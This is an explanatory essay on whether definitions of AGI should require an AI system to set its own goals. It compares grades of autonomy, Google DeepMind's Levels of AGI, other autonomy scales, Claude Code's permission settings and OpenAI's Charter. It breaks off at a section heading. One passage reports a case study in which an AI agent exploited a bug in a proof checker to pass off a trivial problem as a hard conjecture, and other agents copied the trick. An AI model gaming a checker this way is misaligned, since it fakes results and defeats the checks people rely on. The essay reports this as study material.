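# Should definitions of AGI require self-directed goal setting?

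## What it could mean for an AI system to set its own goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies do not agree on a more exact definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and the number of definitions of AGI has grown since.

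Most definitions of AGI combine generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Performance is how well it does a task, usually compared with people who have the relevant skill. A chess program has very high performance and almost no generality. Definitions differ on autonomy, which means acting without continuous human direction. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI puts autonomy on a separate scale, and some popular definitions leave it out.

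Two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose a battery laboratory has an AI research assistant that, on request, reviews the literature, repairs a simulation or designs an experiment as well as an experienced researcher would. It does nothing between requests and has never started a project. A person who cares about generality and performance will probably call it AGI. Another person, who thinks of general intelligence as what a good colleague has, will disagree, because they expect a colleague to have some ideas of their own about what to work on.

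We can tell little about what an AI system could do from its idleness alone. *Against Coercion*, a November 2026 paper, says that most public language models are passive because developers build them to answer requests. It adds that nothing inherent to machines prevents them from initiating action, and that developers are now removing this limit. Even the systems that companies sell as agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, mostly wait for an outside trigger. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the usual triggers as a user's request, an event, a command, a schedule or the result of a tool.

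### Four grades of autonomy

"Acting on its own" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much of the goal a person supplies.

Execution autonomy is choosing the steps and subgoals for a goal that someone else has given. The head of the laboratory asks which of forty electrolytes loses the least capacity over five hundred charging cycles. The assistant decides to calibrate the equipment, discards a dozen candidates after a simulation and repeats a measurement that looks wrong. These are subgoals because the assistant pursues them to complete the comparison, whereas a system pursues a final goal for its own sake. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, place most current AI agents in the category of execution autonomy. People set the goals, and the systems have considerable freedom over subgoals and plans. A driverless taxi needs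 this freedom because it would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it must avoid accidents faster than it could consult anyone.

With goal inference, the system works out an unstated goal that someone else has fixed. For example, the head of the laboratory uploads a folder of test results without a message. The assistant notices that all the cells from one supplier failed early and concludes that she wants to know why. The assistant may be wrong, and she can correct it, because the goal was hers before the assistant guessed it. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, similarly regards inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that estimate what people value, as fundamentally different from a system's revising its own objectives.

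Task selection is choosing what to work on within a broad mandate. In this case, the head of the laboratory tells the assistant to help make longer-lasting batteries and leaves it running. The assistant might rerun a doubtful experiment, read new papers, propose a collaboration or leave people undisturbed. Ferreira calls the difficulty here the activation problem, which is deciding whether anything needs doing now, and whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent. In Ferreira's example, a personal agent notices three things at about the same time: a system at its user's workplace has issued an urgent warning, relatives are sending repeated messages about something at school, and the user has been sitting still for hours. The warning comes first, but the messages would have come first if they had reported that a child was on the way to hospital. The signals alone don't determine the order, so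 the agent has to use judgment, but it judges by what matters to the user.

Self-directed goal setting, the strongest grade, means adopting final goals that nobody assigned. For example, the assistant starts working on a number theory problem in its idle hours, and would continue even after learning that the answer won't help with batteries or benefit anyone in the laboratory. Taking up the same problem in the hope of a faster simulation would be task selection.

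The example also shows why the two cases are hard to tell apart, since someone who sees only the number theory cannot know which is happening. Asking what the assistant would do if the project stopped serving its mandate helps, but even this can mislead, because a system trained to be agreeable might drop anything at the first sign of displeasure. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) cautiously describes language model agents that write their own tasks as bounded at the level of implementation but seemingly unbounded in their behaviour above it, "so it appears they are choosing their own goals".

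### Weak and strong autonomy

Computer scientists argued about these distinctions long before language models. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a hierarchy with three tiers. An object is anything with attributes and possible actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation. The bar for agency is deliberately low, so a cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves that person's goal.

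If every agent took its goals from another agent, the goals would have no original source. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and they need something other than goals to generate them from. Motivations serve this purpose. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead to goals but is not itself a goal. In Luck and d'Inverno's example, greed is not a goal because it does not describe a state of the world, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

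Eight years later, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe described in *Autonomy* how this might work in a machine. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or variable. Hunger, for example, grows with the time since the last meal. The agent acts when a motivation's strength passes a threshold, or lets the strongest motivation take control. It then searches a store of known goals for those that would best satisfy its motivations, avoiding any that conflict with goals it already has.

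How self-directed this makes a system depends on where its motivations come from. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, which they define as fitting tyres to cars on a production line; hunger, which means keeping up its power supply; and self-preservation, which means avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, the robot drops the tyres and generates the goal of recharging. They consider it autonomous because nobody imposed that goal at that moment. But its achievement motivation is a job that a designer gave it, and by the four grades above the robot shows something closer to task selection.

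One could object that human motivations also have outside sources, in evolution and upbringing, so a test that disqualifies the robot for having a designer might disqualify everyone. That is a fair objection to a test of what caused the goals. It is weaker if "assigned" means that someone specified what the system was to pursue, which is true of the tyres but not of most people's interest in number theory. Here, self-directed goal setting means having goals that no one else specified, though those goals can still have outside causes.

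Luck and colleagues also distinguished two views of autonomy that their field tended to conflate. The weak view defines autonomy as independence from others, which comes in degrees. The strong view defines it as the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. An agent that is autonomous in the strong sense can depend heavily on others, and can even choose to submit to someone's authority for its own reasons.

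Yamada uses similar words somewhat differently, following the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. Weak autonomy means choosing and carrying out actions to pursue goals that come from outside, while strong autonomy means setting one's own goals and values. Execution autonomy, goal inference and task selection all count as weak, because in each another party has set the final goal, however loosely. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a reward, also counts as weak, because its designers normally define the reward. Yamada treats the range from weak to strong as a continuous spectrum, whereas Luck and colleagues saw a yes-or-no property.

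Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's distinction between weak and strong *agency* differs from both of those above. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) summarize weak agency as independent execution, communication, responsiveness to the environment and goal-directed initiative, and strong agency as adding human-like states such as belief, intention and emotion. A system could have all of these properties and still take its final goals from its owner.

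There is a little evidence on whether people assign responsibility differently when an AI system chooses its own goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user asks for money and specifies the hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the system chooses to hack. In the third, the system itself comes to want influence and decides to hack to pay for it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses.

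| Who chose what | Mean rating of the AI | Mean rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62 | 82 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78 | 48 |

Ratings of responsibility shifted towards the AI when it chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The study had about fifty people in each group and used a single story about a crime, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Responsibility for harm is also a different matter from general intelligence. Still, the result makes it harder to take for granted that the important change comes when an AI chooses its own goals.

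### Ability, permission and tendency

A definition that requires goal setting could mean that the system is able to set goals, that it is allowed to, or that it tends to. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The laboratory's assistant might be able to choose projects while its settings forbid it to start one. If those settings were relaxed, it might still wait for instructions.

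Setting its own goals can mean that a system has permission to do so, which is the sense engineers and lawyers often need. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without a user's involvement, and so treats it as a design decision separate from the agent's capacities. Luck and colleagues describe adjustable autonomy in much the same way, comparing it to an employer giving an employee more freedom as trust grows. Ferreira goes furthest, calling an agent autonomous when nobody holds a revocable mandate over it and delegated when somebody does, regardless of where its goals came from. A program that learns a game by playing against itself counts as autonomous, while a research assistant that devised its own final goals would still count as delegated if the laboratory held a mandate over it.

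A system's authority to set its own goals is a sensible basis for deciding who answers for its behaviour, but a poor test of general intelligence. A laboratory could turn its assistant into AGI and back again by changing the terms of that authority, without changing what the assistant can do.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes an experiment relevant to both the ability and the tendency to set goals. Szeider ran six leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, three times each. He told each model in a prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. In each run, the software called the model ten times in a row, passing its closing note from each cycle to the next. The model had a memory store and could write to a human operator, who rarely wrote unless the model wrote first.

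All 18 runs produced organised activity. In seven, the model set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. In four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the remaining seven it reflected philosophically on its own nature. The choice depended strongly on the model. The two OpenAI models set themselves projects in all six of their runs, and Opus turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. In one run, OpenAI's o3 chose to study the behaviour of ant colonies. It outlined what it knew, proposed a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm with "negative pheromones", worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps by reasoning and found four bugs.

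This is decent evidence that models of 2025 could choose and sustain a project when invited to, and that different models had different tendencies, but it is weaker evidence of self-directed goal setting. The prompt also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore, which could be read as a very broad mandate. In one Gemini run, the operator repeated that the agent had to generate its own goals. The loop restarted the models whether or not they had anything to do, so the experiment could not show whether they would have begun unasked. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and architecture and does not claim that the models have real self-awareness.

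The three demands also differ in how easily they can be tested. Permission can be checked in written records. Testers can observe tendency in a system's behaviour, although it varies with the prompt and the surroundings. Ability is the hardest to test, at least when a system seems to lack it, because a system trained to wait for requests looks the same from outside as one that can't set its own goals.

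### Required, excluded, graded or silent

A definition of AGI can address autonomy explicitly in three ways. It can require autonomy, in which case the battery laboratory's assistant fails however good its work is. It can exclude autonomy from the criteria by stating that prompted performance, meaning what a system does when a person gives it the task, is enough. The assistant then passes if its generality and performance suffice. An AGI could still be autonomous under this definition, but its autonomy would not affect whether it qualifies. Or the definition can grade autonomy, so that the assistant's level of autonomy is reported alongside its other results.

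If a definition of AGI leaves out whether a system must set its own goals, two competent judges may apply it to the same assistant and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. This is why Aguilera Briones counts only silence on the question as a failure. The paper presents a framework for judging definitions of AGI by five criteria, and an audit of who wrote each definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. Four of the criteria are whether a definition yields a workable test, whether it demands breadth, what standard of comparison it uses and how stable it is over time. The other is whether it makes clear if autonomous goal setting is required, excluded or graded. A definition scores high on this criterion if it explicitly requires or excludes goal setting, provided that a judge could check the conditions. It scores partial if a reader can only infer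 its position from its structure, and low if a reader cannot tell whether prompted performance counts.

Aguilera Briones applied this to five families of definitions, using one example of each. Only Levels of AGI scored high on autonomy. OpenAI's Charter scored partial because it names autonomy but gives no verifiable condition for it. Two approaches that state no position also scored partial, one based on human psychometric tests and the other on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The popular idea that AGI is whatever outperforms people at most cognitive tasks received the only low score.

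These scores call for some caution. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that no independent raters have tested whether they would reach the same results. The low-scoring example is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from recurring formulations, so no actual author has had the chance to dispute its score. The criterion is also somewhat loose. Its question is about autonomous goal setting, but its scoring rule refers to autonomy in general, and Levels of AGI scores high for grading how people and systems interact. A definition could specify exactly how much execution autonomy it requires, score high, and still give a judge no information about self-chosen goals.

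The harm in leaving autonomy out of a definition of AGI depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes. The first is adjudication, which means settling whether a particular system is AGI in a way that independent evaluators can check and interested parties cannot bend. The framework's scores all relate to this purpose. The second is coordination, which means giving different groups a shared vocabulary. It can tolerate vagueness that would ruin a verdict, and silence about autonomy may even help, since people who disagree about self-chosen goals can still sign the same document. The third is forecasting when AGI will arrive, which favours definitions that follow measurable trends. The fourth is triggering precautions early, where a false alarm is more acceptable than it would be in a public verdict. A requirement of self-directed goal setting would work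 against this last purpose, because the battery laboratory's assistant would trigger no precautions, whatever it could do on request, until it began choosing its own goals.

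## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which put autonomy on a separate scale

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework grades autonomy separately from capability, and only capability determines whether a system is AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024) and proposed two scales. One rates what a system can do, and the other describes how much of the work people leave to it.

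### How the framework rates ability

The ability scale combines performance and generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The scale rates both kinds on the same six levels of performance, most of which compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English.

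| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | A service that passes tasks to human workers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
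| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, which plays chess | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best matches many older definitions of AGI. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also use AGI to mean Competent AGI. They say that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to qualify.

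That judgement is hard to check, because the framework does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%. Aguilera Briones says the framework has an explicit structure but "unfinished operationalization", and that the choice of benchmarks, certification and future revisions remain tied to the company that wrote it. The division into narrow and general is also coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for this and proposed five levels of generality.

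Morris and colleagues give six principles for defining AGI, three of which bear on autonomy. One is to focus on capabilities rather than processes, which means judging a system by what it accomplishes and not how. They use this principle to rule out requirements such as consciousness or human-like understanding. The same reasoning would rule out requiring a system's goals to come from something like hunger or greed, but it would still allow a definition to require that the system be able to produce goals, because that is a capability.

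Another principle is to focus on potential rather than deployment. A system that has been shown to be capable of the tasks is AGI even if nobody uses it, because requiring deployment would make the classification depend on legal, ethical and social obstacles. The battery laboratory's assistant could therefore qualify by doing work on request, even if the laboratory never let it start a project on its own.

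The third is to include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking and learning. Morris and colleagues consider the abilities to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help prerequisites for generality. This brings the definition closer to autonomy, because a system needs these abilities most when nobody is directing it.

"Levels of AGI" offers little direct argument for leaving autonomy out of the definition. It quotes the words "highly autonomous" from the definition in OpenAI's Charter but discusses only that definition's reference to economically valuable work. Its conclusion says only that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

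### The six levels of autonomy

The autonomy scale describes how a person and an AI system divide the work. Morris and colleagues also predict what level of ability is likely to make each arrangement workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Ability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
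| 2, AI as a Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, AI as a Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
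| 5, AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The main claim *Levels of AGI* makes about this table is that greater ability makes more levels of autonomy workable, but designers and users still choose among them. The paper compares this to driving: even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, learners and examiners will need cars without automation, and some people will drive for pleasure. Likewise, it says, "We may develop an AGI, but choose not to deploy it autonomously".

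Genewein and colleagues agree that a system could in theory have high cognitive ability without agency. However, they expect economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, which would push developers towards autonomous systems. Most companies may therefore make the same choice, even though each is free to choose otherwise.

"Levels of AGI" presents its levels as a way to compare models, measure progress and assess risk, and attaches no contract or legal rule to any of them. Different autonomy levels bring different risks. At autonomy level 2, for example, users may trust the system too much, while level 5 raises the possibility of misalignment and concentrated power. Competent AGI is a performance level, so a regulator told only that a system had reached it would lack much of what they need to know.

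The scale mainly measures how much people let a system do, so two laboratories could run identical copies of an assistant at levels 1 and 4. Earlier scales of automation measured how much control a designer gives up to the computer, whereas Morris and colleagues describe a style of interaction. Their scale also doesn't specify who chooses the final goals. The table mentions goals only at level 3, where the person and the system coordinate them. Even the example at level 5 is a personal assistant, which presumably serves its owner's purposes. Of the four grades of autonomy, the scale covers execution autonomy well and leaves room for goal inference and task selection, but it has no level for a system that chooses its own final goals, such as an assistant that takes up number theory for its own sake.

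Readers can easily miss this separation. The paper's abstract lists levels of "performance, generality, and autonomy" together, and Aguilera Briones calls autonomy the framework's third axis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) goes further and describes the framework as tracking progress in AI capability along an autonomy axis. Anyone who relied on that description would conclude that a more autonomous system is closer to AGI, which is not what Morris and colleagues meant.

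### One coding agent on both scales

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how the two scales work in practice. In its strictest ordinary setting, it asks the user for approval before each edit to a software project's files and each command it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes a setting that turns off all these prompts. Suppose a programmer gives the same model the same task under each setting.

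| Setting | Level of ability | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each command or edit | Emerging AGI | 2, AI as a Consultant |
| No approvals | Emerging AGI | 4, AI as an Expert |

The ability rating follows from Genewein and colleagues' view that current models fall short of Competent AGI, although Claude Code would rate much higher on programming alone. With approvals on, level 2 fits because the agent does substantial work but only when a person calls on it. One could argue for level 3 if the programmer and the agent shape the plan together. With approvals off, the agent leads the work and the programmer gives feedback, which is level 4. Level 5 would be too high because Morris and colleagues assume that a system at that level acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight, and Anthropic calls running Claude Code with approvals off unsafe in most situations.

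The programmer changes the agent's autonomy by two levels with one setting. Because autonomy has its own scale, nobody has to reconsider whether the model is AGI.

Some evidence suggests that what AI systems can do also differs from what real users let them do. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that the longest uninterrupted Claude Code sessions nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. This evidence is limited because the figure covers only the longest sessions, and users may have started to assign longer tasks.

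Permission settings can also be a misleading measure of human control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, but a user who approves out of habit has less control over the agent than the setting suggests. Users may still supervise an agent when the prompts are removed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which shows far fewer prompts, the default on several plans, and this change raised the agent's level of autonomy for many users.

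Claude Code also casts some doubt on the predictions in the autonomy table, which pairs level 4 with Expert AGI. Programmers can use Claude Code at that level with a model rated two levels below Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues allow for this, since they expect general systems to have uneven abilities and to be given more autonomy on the tasks that suit them. But it means that a system's overall level of AGI is a poor predictor of how much autonomy people will give it on a particular task.

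### Where the separation is incomplete

Generality already includes some of the abilities a system needs to direct itself. Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to test whether a system can learn new skills, choose suitable ways to learn them, predict how well it will do, ask for help at the right time and understand what people think. An assistant with a broad mandate needs these abilities to choose its projects. For instance, before it spends a week on a new simulation method, it should judge whether it can learn the method and whether the head of the laboratory would want it to.

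Morris and colleagues add that autonomy levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system is strong in some of these abilities. Progress on one scale therefore tends to bring progress on the other. But generality does not include any reason for a system to pursue one thing over another when nobody has asked it to do anything.

Performance ratings also partly depend on execution autonomy, because the framework favours open-ended, interactive tasks that resemble real work. A system that needed a person to choose every step could not complete many of these tasks, so it would get a low rating for performance as well as for autonomy.

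Task selection might be added to the framework in the same way, but only as something a system can do when asked. According to Morris and colleagues, identifying tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. People can typically decide what to work on, and the framework's benchmark is meant to accept new tasks. A tester would have to present this decision as a task, though, perhaps by describing a laboratory and its budget and asking the assistant to choose a project. A good answer would show that the assistant can make the choice, but whether it ever does so unasked would not affect its rating, because the framework rates potential.

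Morris and colleagues focus on a system's potential, but this conflicts with their conclusion that benchmarks should approximate performance in real use. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but say it may be only Competent in practice, because most people struggle to write good prompts for it. If testers measured Claude Code by its performance in real use, the permission setting could affect its rating for ability. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, though the most productive programmers may simply have been quicker to adopt auto mode. Any real difference between the settings would affect the results of a test of performance in use but not those of a test of potential.

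The assumption of alignment at level 5 causes a different problem. Whether a system acts as people intend, and consults them when it should, depends on its tendencies as well as its permissions. Suppose two companies give their agents complete freedom, but only one agent is trustworthy. If the assumption is part of the definition, only the trustworthy agent is at level 5, and the more dangerous one has no clear place on the scale. Yet the table lists misalignment among the risks of level 5. One way to reconcile the two is to read the risk as giving full autonomy to a system that people wrongly believe is aligned.

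A scale of permission also captures little about behaviour that nobody planned. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Without being told to, several agents then confronted the cheats, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Their objection may have come from values they learned in training, so this is not clear evidence of self-chosen final goals. But such behaviour matters to the question, and the autonomy scale would put the cheats and the boycotters at the same level.

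### Goal setting among ten cognitive faculties

Google DeepMind researchers later proposed a more detailed way to measure ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 16 March 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

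They propose testing a system on private tasks for each faculty and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This standard is easier to meet than the one in Levels of AGI, which compares systems with people who have the relevant skill.

Executive functions, the abilities that support goal-directed behaviour, include planning and "goal setting and maintenance". Burnell and colleagues define goal setting and maintenance as the ability to set and maintain goals in order to organise and direct action. Planning means working out a sequence of actions to achieve particular goals, and breaking a problem into subgoals is part of problem solving.

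Their list of faculties does not include motivation, although one of the two works they cite on goal setting is a 1994 article by Dickinson and Balleine called *Motivational control of goal-directed action*. They also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. They consider propensities important for deployment decisions but beyond the scope of their paper.

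Goal setting thus counts towards general intelligence in this framework, but only as an ability. The definition does not distinguish final goals from subgoals. A test might measure task selection by telling the laboratory's assistant to improve the batteries, then observing whether it sets sensible targets and keeps to them when irrelevant requests arrive. Testing for goals that nobody assigned would be much harder, because the test's instructions themselves assign a goal.

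Burnell and colleagues think a serious weakness in any faculty would probably prevent a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do. By that standard, an assistant would fall short of human generality if it could not set a sensible goal even when asked, but not if it could set one and simply stayed idle. Researchers lacked good tests for this ability. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. They named executive functions among the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests across the five.

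The term AGI once had a closer connection to autonomy. Shane Legg, a co-author of both Google DeepMind frameworks, suggested the term in 2001 for a book published in 2007. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book's definition required a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control".

### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades autonomy by the user's role. It illustrates five levels with the same agent and the same request, for a report on generative AI in the United States. The agent's model, tools and surroundings don't change between levels.

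| Level | Role of the user | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for searches and summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The user only removes obstacles and signs off important actions |
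| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs or shut the agent down, but cannot otherwise intervene |

The names describe the person, so "consultant" refers to the user here and to the AI in Google DeepMind's table. The Knight essay also ties autonomy less closely to ability. A developer could make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a limited one run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks.

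Claude Code does not fit neatly into these levels. With approvals on, it can plan a whole job, like a level 4 agent, but it asks permission for every step, which is closer to level 1. With approvals off, the user can still interrupt and redirect it, so it does not quite reach level 5. The essay also warns against overstating the difference between the top levels. An agent that can earn money on its own once a user clicks to approve may be about as risky as one that needs no approval, which is a realistic concern given the 97% approval rate.

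Like Google DeepMind's table, the Knight levels do not include self-directed goal setting. The essay defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. At every level, therefore, the goal comes from a user, and the level 5 agent writes its report because a user requested one.

The essay suggests that outside bodies could issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent operates with particular tools in a particular setting. Testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it did not reach the required success rate, they would add increasing help from a user until it did. The least help it needed would determine its level. But this measures ability, which the essay set out to keep separate from autonomy. If the laboratory's assistant passed every task alone, it would rate as level 5, even if the laboratory had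 designed it to ask before each action.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They treat it as separate from generality, effectiveness and the complexity of an agent's goals. On a natural reading of this definition, Claude Code has the same autonomy whether its approvals are on or off, because the setting does not change the agent's capacities.

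*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes autonomy one of ten components of a single index that runs up to AGI and beyond. The autonomy component depends on how many actions a system takes without interruption, up to a fixed cap. The index is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the components together, so a very low score on one lowers the whole index.

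Suppose the cap is 100 actions, all ten components have equal weight, and an approval counts as an interruption. With approvals off, an agent that takes 100 actions in a row gets an autonomy score of 1. With approvals on, it stops after every action and gets 0.01. Before any recalibration, that alone would lower the agent's overall index by about 37%, even though the model and its capabilities are the same.

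## OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous"

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition makes autonomy a condition of being AGI, so it excludes a system that needs a person to steer it, while Levels of AGI allows such a system to be AGI.

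OpenAI did not explain "highly autonomous" any further. This mattered because one of its public promises and its contract with Microsoft both depended on when AGI arrived.

### What the definition requires

The phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. Beating the average accountant is much easier than beating the best one, which is roughly the difference between Competent and Superhuman AGI in Google DeepMind's terms. Since the definition concerns paid work, the most natural comparison is probably with the person an employer would otherwise hire.

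"Most economically valuable work" is also ambiguous. It could be measured in jobs, hours or wages. Read literally, it includes physical work such as bricklaying, nursing and cooking, so a system without a body might never reach "most", however well it wrote software. Levels of AGI avoids this problem by covering only non-physical tasks. Which work is valuable also changes over time. When software can do a task cheaply, people stop paying much for it, and the work that stays valuable is whatever machines still do badly. A fair assessor would have to fix the list of jobs at some date, and the Charter doesn't specify one.

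"Highly autonomous" at least excludes joint performance by a human and an AI. A chemist who checks every step the battery laboratory's assistant takes might do better with its help than any chemist working alone. In that case, only the pair has outperformed humans. To meet the definition, the assistant needs enough execution autonomy to finish the job alone.

The Charter probably requires little more than that. "Highly" implies that autonomy comes in degrees, which fits Luck and colleagues' weak view of autonomy but not their strong one. Work has economic value because somebody will pay for it, so a customer or an employer usually sets its purpose. Having its own final goals would not make a system better at such work, and might make it worse if those goals conflicted with the work. The Charter also discusses AGI's deployment and includes a promise to ensure that AGI is "used for the benefit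 of all", which suggests that people would direct it.

OpenAI's later statements fit this reading. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a web page published after the Charter, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention autonomy. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it expects a key long-term role for people to be "deciding what is worth doing". OpenAI would be unlikely to reserve that decision for people if it wanted AGI to choose its own final goals. Still, these pages are better evidence of what OpenAI means now than of what it meant in 2018.

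Engineers were calling cars and drones autonomous long before the 2018 Charter, even though a passenger or commander chose the destination. A "highly autonomous" machine therefore need not choose its own ends, even though we expect an autonomous person to do so.

### Jobs that include choosing the work

Some valuable jobs consist largely of task selection, which demands more than execution autonomy. The laboratory's chief scientist has a mandate to make longer-lasting batteries and must decide which chemistry to bet on. A company founder may start with even less, perhaps only investors' money and their expectation of a profit. A system that could run any experiment on request but could not tell which were worth running would not outperform a good chief scientist.

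Ordinary jobs involve some task selection, as those of founders and chief scientists do. A nurse decides which patient to see first, and a shopkeeper decides what to stock. A system that waited for instructions on every such point would do these jobs worse than a person. The Charter therefore probably requires a moderate amount of task selection, even if the word "most" excludes founders and chief scientists, whose jobs are few but count for more if work is measured by pay. The requirement comes more from the word "work" than from "autonomous".

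Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people hesitate to call OpenAI's latest models AGI, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and the system fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests indiscriminately. One case proves little, since many new shops lose money under human managers. But paying a bill and answering a request are both easy, so the system seems to have failed at judging what mattered.

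Even a founder's job does not clearly require self-directed goal setting. A founder may start a battery company because she cares about clean energy, a concern nobody assigned her. But investors could give a machine the goal of building a profitable battery company, and customers would pay the same for the batteries. Founders are also valuable because they notice needs that nobody has thought to assign, but a machine could show the same initiative in pursuing the investors' goal. The Charter's standard is economic output, so equal results count equally whether the goal was chosen or assigned.

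Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its employees a more detailed account of its route to AGI, with five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. At the top stage, AI could do the work of an entire organisation. It would have to choose many of its own tasks, since organisations continually decide what to work on, but an organisation's owners can still set its purpose.

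### The promise to stop competing

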